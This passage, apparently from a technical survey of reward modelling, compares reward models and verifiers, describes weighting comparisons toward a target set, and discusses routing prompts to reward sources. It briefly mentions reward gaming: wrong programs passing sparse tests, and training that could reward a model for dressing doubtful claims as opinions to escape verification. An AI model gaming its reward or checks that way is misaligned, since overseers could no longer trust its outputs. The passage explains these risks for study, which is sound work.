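Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can improve conversation and maintain other abilities. But a model trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 13.4 points lower on multiple-choice knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model may have forgotten some facts, or it may have become worse at answering in the expected format. Its better score on obscure facts makes the second explanation more plausible. Still, reward models from the same family did about as well as a verifier on MATH500, so success on mathematics doesn't guarantee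 success on other factual questions.

Like Yin and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics did worse in conversation than models trained on chat with a reward model. On WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests from −100 to 100, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored −10.2, while their own model of the same size scored 38.1. The two models were trained quite differently, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the reward. When they mixed chat and mathematics prompts in equal parts, performance improved on both.

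### Reweighting pooled comparisons

A developer can also keep all the comparisons together and count some of them more than others. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each comparison its own weight in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^w(r) = -\sum_i w_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

A small, carefully labelled *target set* determines the weights. Every weight starts at 1. After some training, the method calculates how the loss on the target set would have changed if each comparison had counted slightly more. It then raises the weights of comparisons that would have reduced the loss, lowers the others, and repeats.

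Driss and colleagues applied this to 155,577 comparisons by visitors to LMArena's website. Their target set was 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. On a separate test set of the same kind, an ordinary reward model with half a billion parameters had a loss of 0.663. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model had learned very little about technical correctness from the visitors' choices. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557, so the probability that the reward model typically gave to the correct label rose from about 52% to 57%.

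That is still far from a verifier, but the method works where no program can check the answer. It is also fairly easy to reuse. Driss and colleagues learned weights with the small model and used them to improve reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. A simple formula based on each comparison's text could also assign weights to new comparisons. With a fixed supply of target comparisons, they got the best results by keeping 250 to guide the weights and adding the rest to the training data. They measured the reward models' loss and how well their scores ranked language models, but not how a language model would behave after training against those scores.

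A reward model fitted to one target can get worse at others. In the earlier example, a model with a single weight for bullet points predicted that 70% of people like them in both advice and poems, although the true figures were 75% for advice and 25% for poems. Counting each comparison of poems nine times, to make up for their smaller number, changes the prediction to 50%, which is better for poems but worse for advice. A developer who cared about both would need two reward models, each with its own weights, or a network flexible enough to learn the exception.

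Choosing a target set also means choosing whose judgments count. Pharmacists' labels would be a good target for questions about doses. But if the target set covered the death penalty, the method would tend to reduce the influence of annotators who disagreed with the people who labelled it, just as it reduces the influence of bots, because the loss on the target set doesn't separate minority views from bad labels.

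### Deciding which reward a prompt gets

Using several reward sources requires a *router*, a person or program that decides which source scores each prompt. Nemotron-Cascade made this decision when choosing the datasets for each stage. It left out true-or-false and multiple-choice mathematics questions, because a model can guess the answers, and proofs, because they are hard to check. It also dropped programming problems with too few tests, since a wrong program could pass. So even within mathematics and programming, a simple verifier suits only some questions.

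Verifiers also make mistakes. When Yin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter base model on MBPP, it scored 9.8% because many of its programs contained the written code for a new line instead of an actual line break. Correcting this raised the score to 43.1%. Random verifier mistakes would do limited harm. If a verifier rejected one right answer in ten and accepted one wrong answer in ten, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers would shrink from 1 to 0.8, but right answers would still earn more on average. A mistake in the reference answer is worse. If the answer key gives 8 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol, the wrong dose is rewarded every time. As with a misconception that all the annotators share, there are no dissenting votes to suggest an error. Wang, Lee and colleagues guarded against such errors by having DeepSeek-R1 attempt each mathematics problem up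 to eight times and discarding problems with ambiguous answers.

Many factual questions have no answer key. Reference books give the daily limit for paracetamol, but they can't settle whether a particular man would have lived if his daughter had called a doctor on Monday. Using a language model as the verifier doesn't solve this, because the one Yin and colleagues used for web questions also needed a reference answer. The reward model usually scores answers to such questions, although these are often the answers in which annotators are most likely to miss an error.

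Other prompts contain more than one kind of question. A user might ask whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment in her city, and whether the city should introduce one. A verifier with a good reference could check the first part of the answer but not the second. A reward model would score both together, so a fair-minded tone could offset a false claim about employment. The developer could score the parts separately and put accuracy first, as NVIDIA did with word limits. But that requires a reference on employment that economists accept, and somebody would still have to decide how to judge the second part.

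Even a question with one checkable answer can be a mixed task, because the explanation matters too. On the web questions, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1 to 47.8 without lowering the MATH500 score. It did lower the MBPP score by 6.1 points, so the verifier was still useful.

A router that reads only the prompt at least can't be influenced by the language model's answer. If it also read the answer, training could reward the language model for presenting doubtful claims as opinions, which no verifier would check.

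Developers can instead do the routing when they collect labels. Skywork-Reward-V2 used different instructions for objective and controversial pairs before pooling them. Misclassifying a pair at this stage may produce one bad label among millions, but sending a prompt to the wrong reward source during reinforcement learning gives every answer to that prompt the wrong kind of reward.
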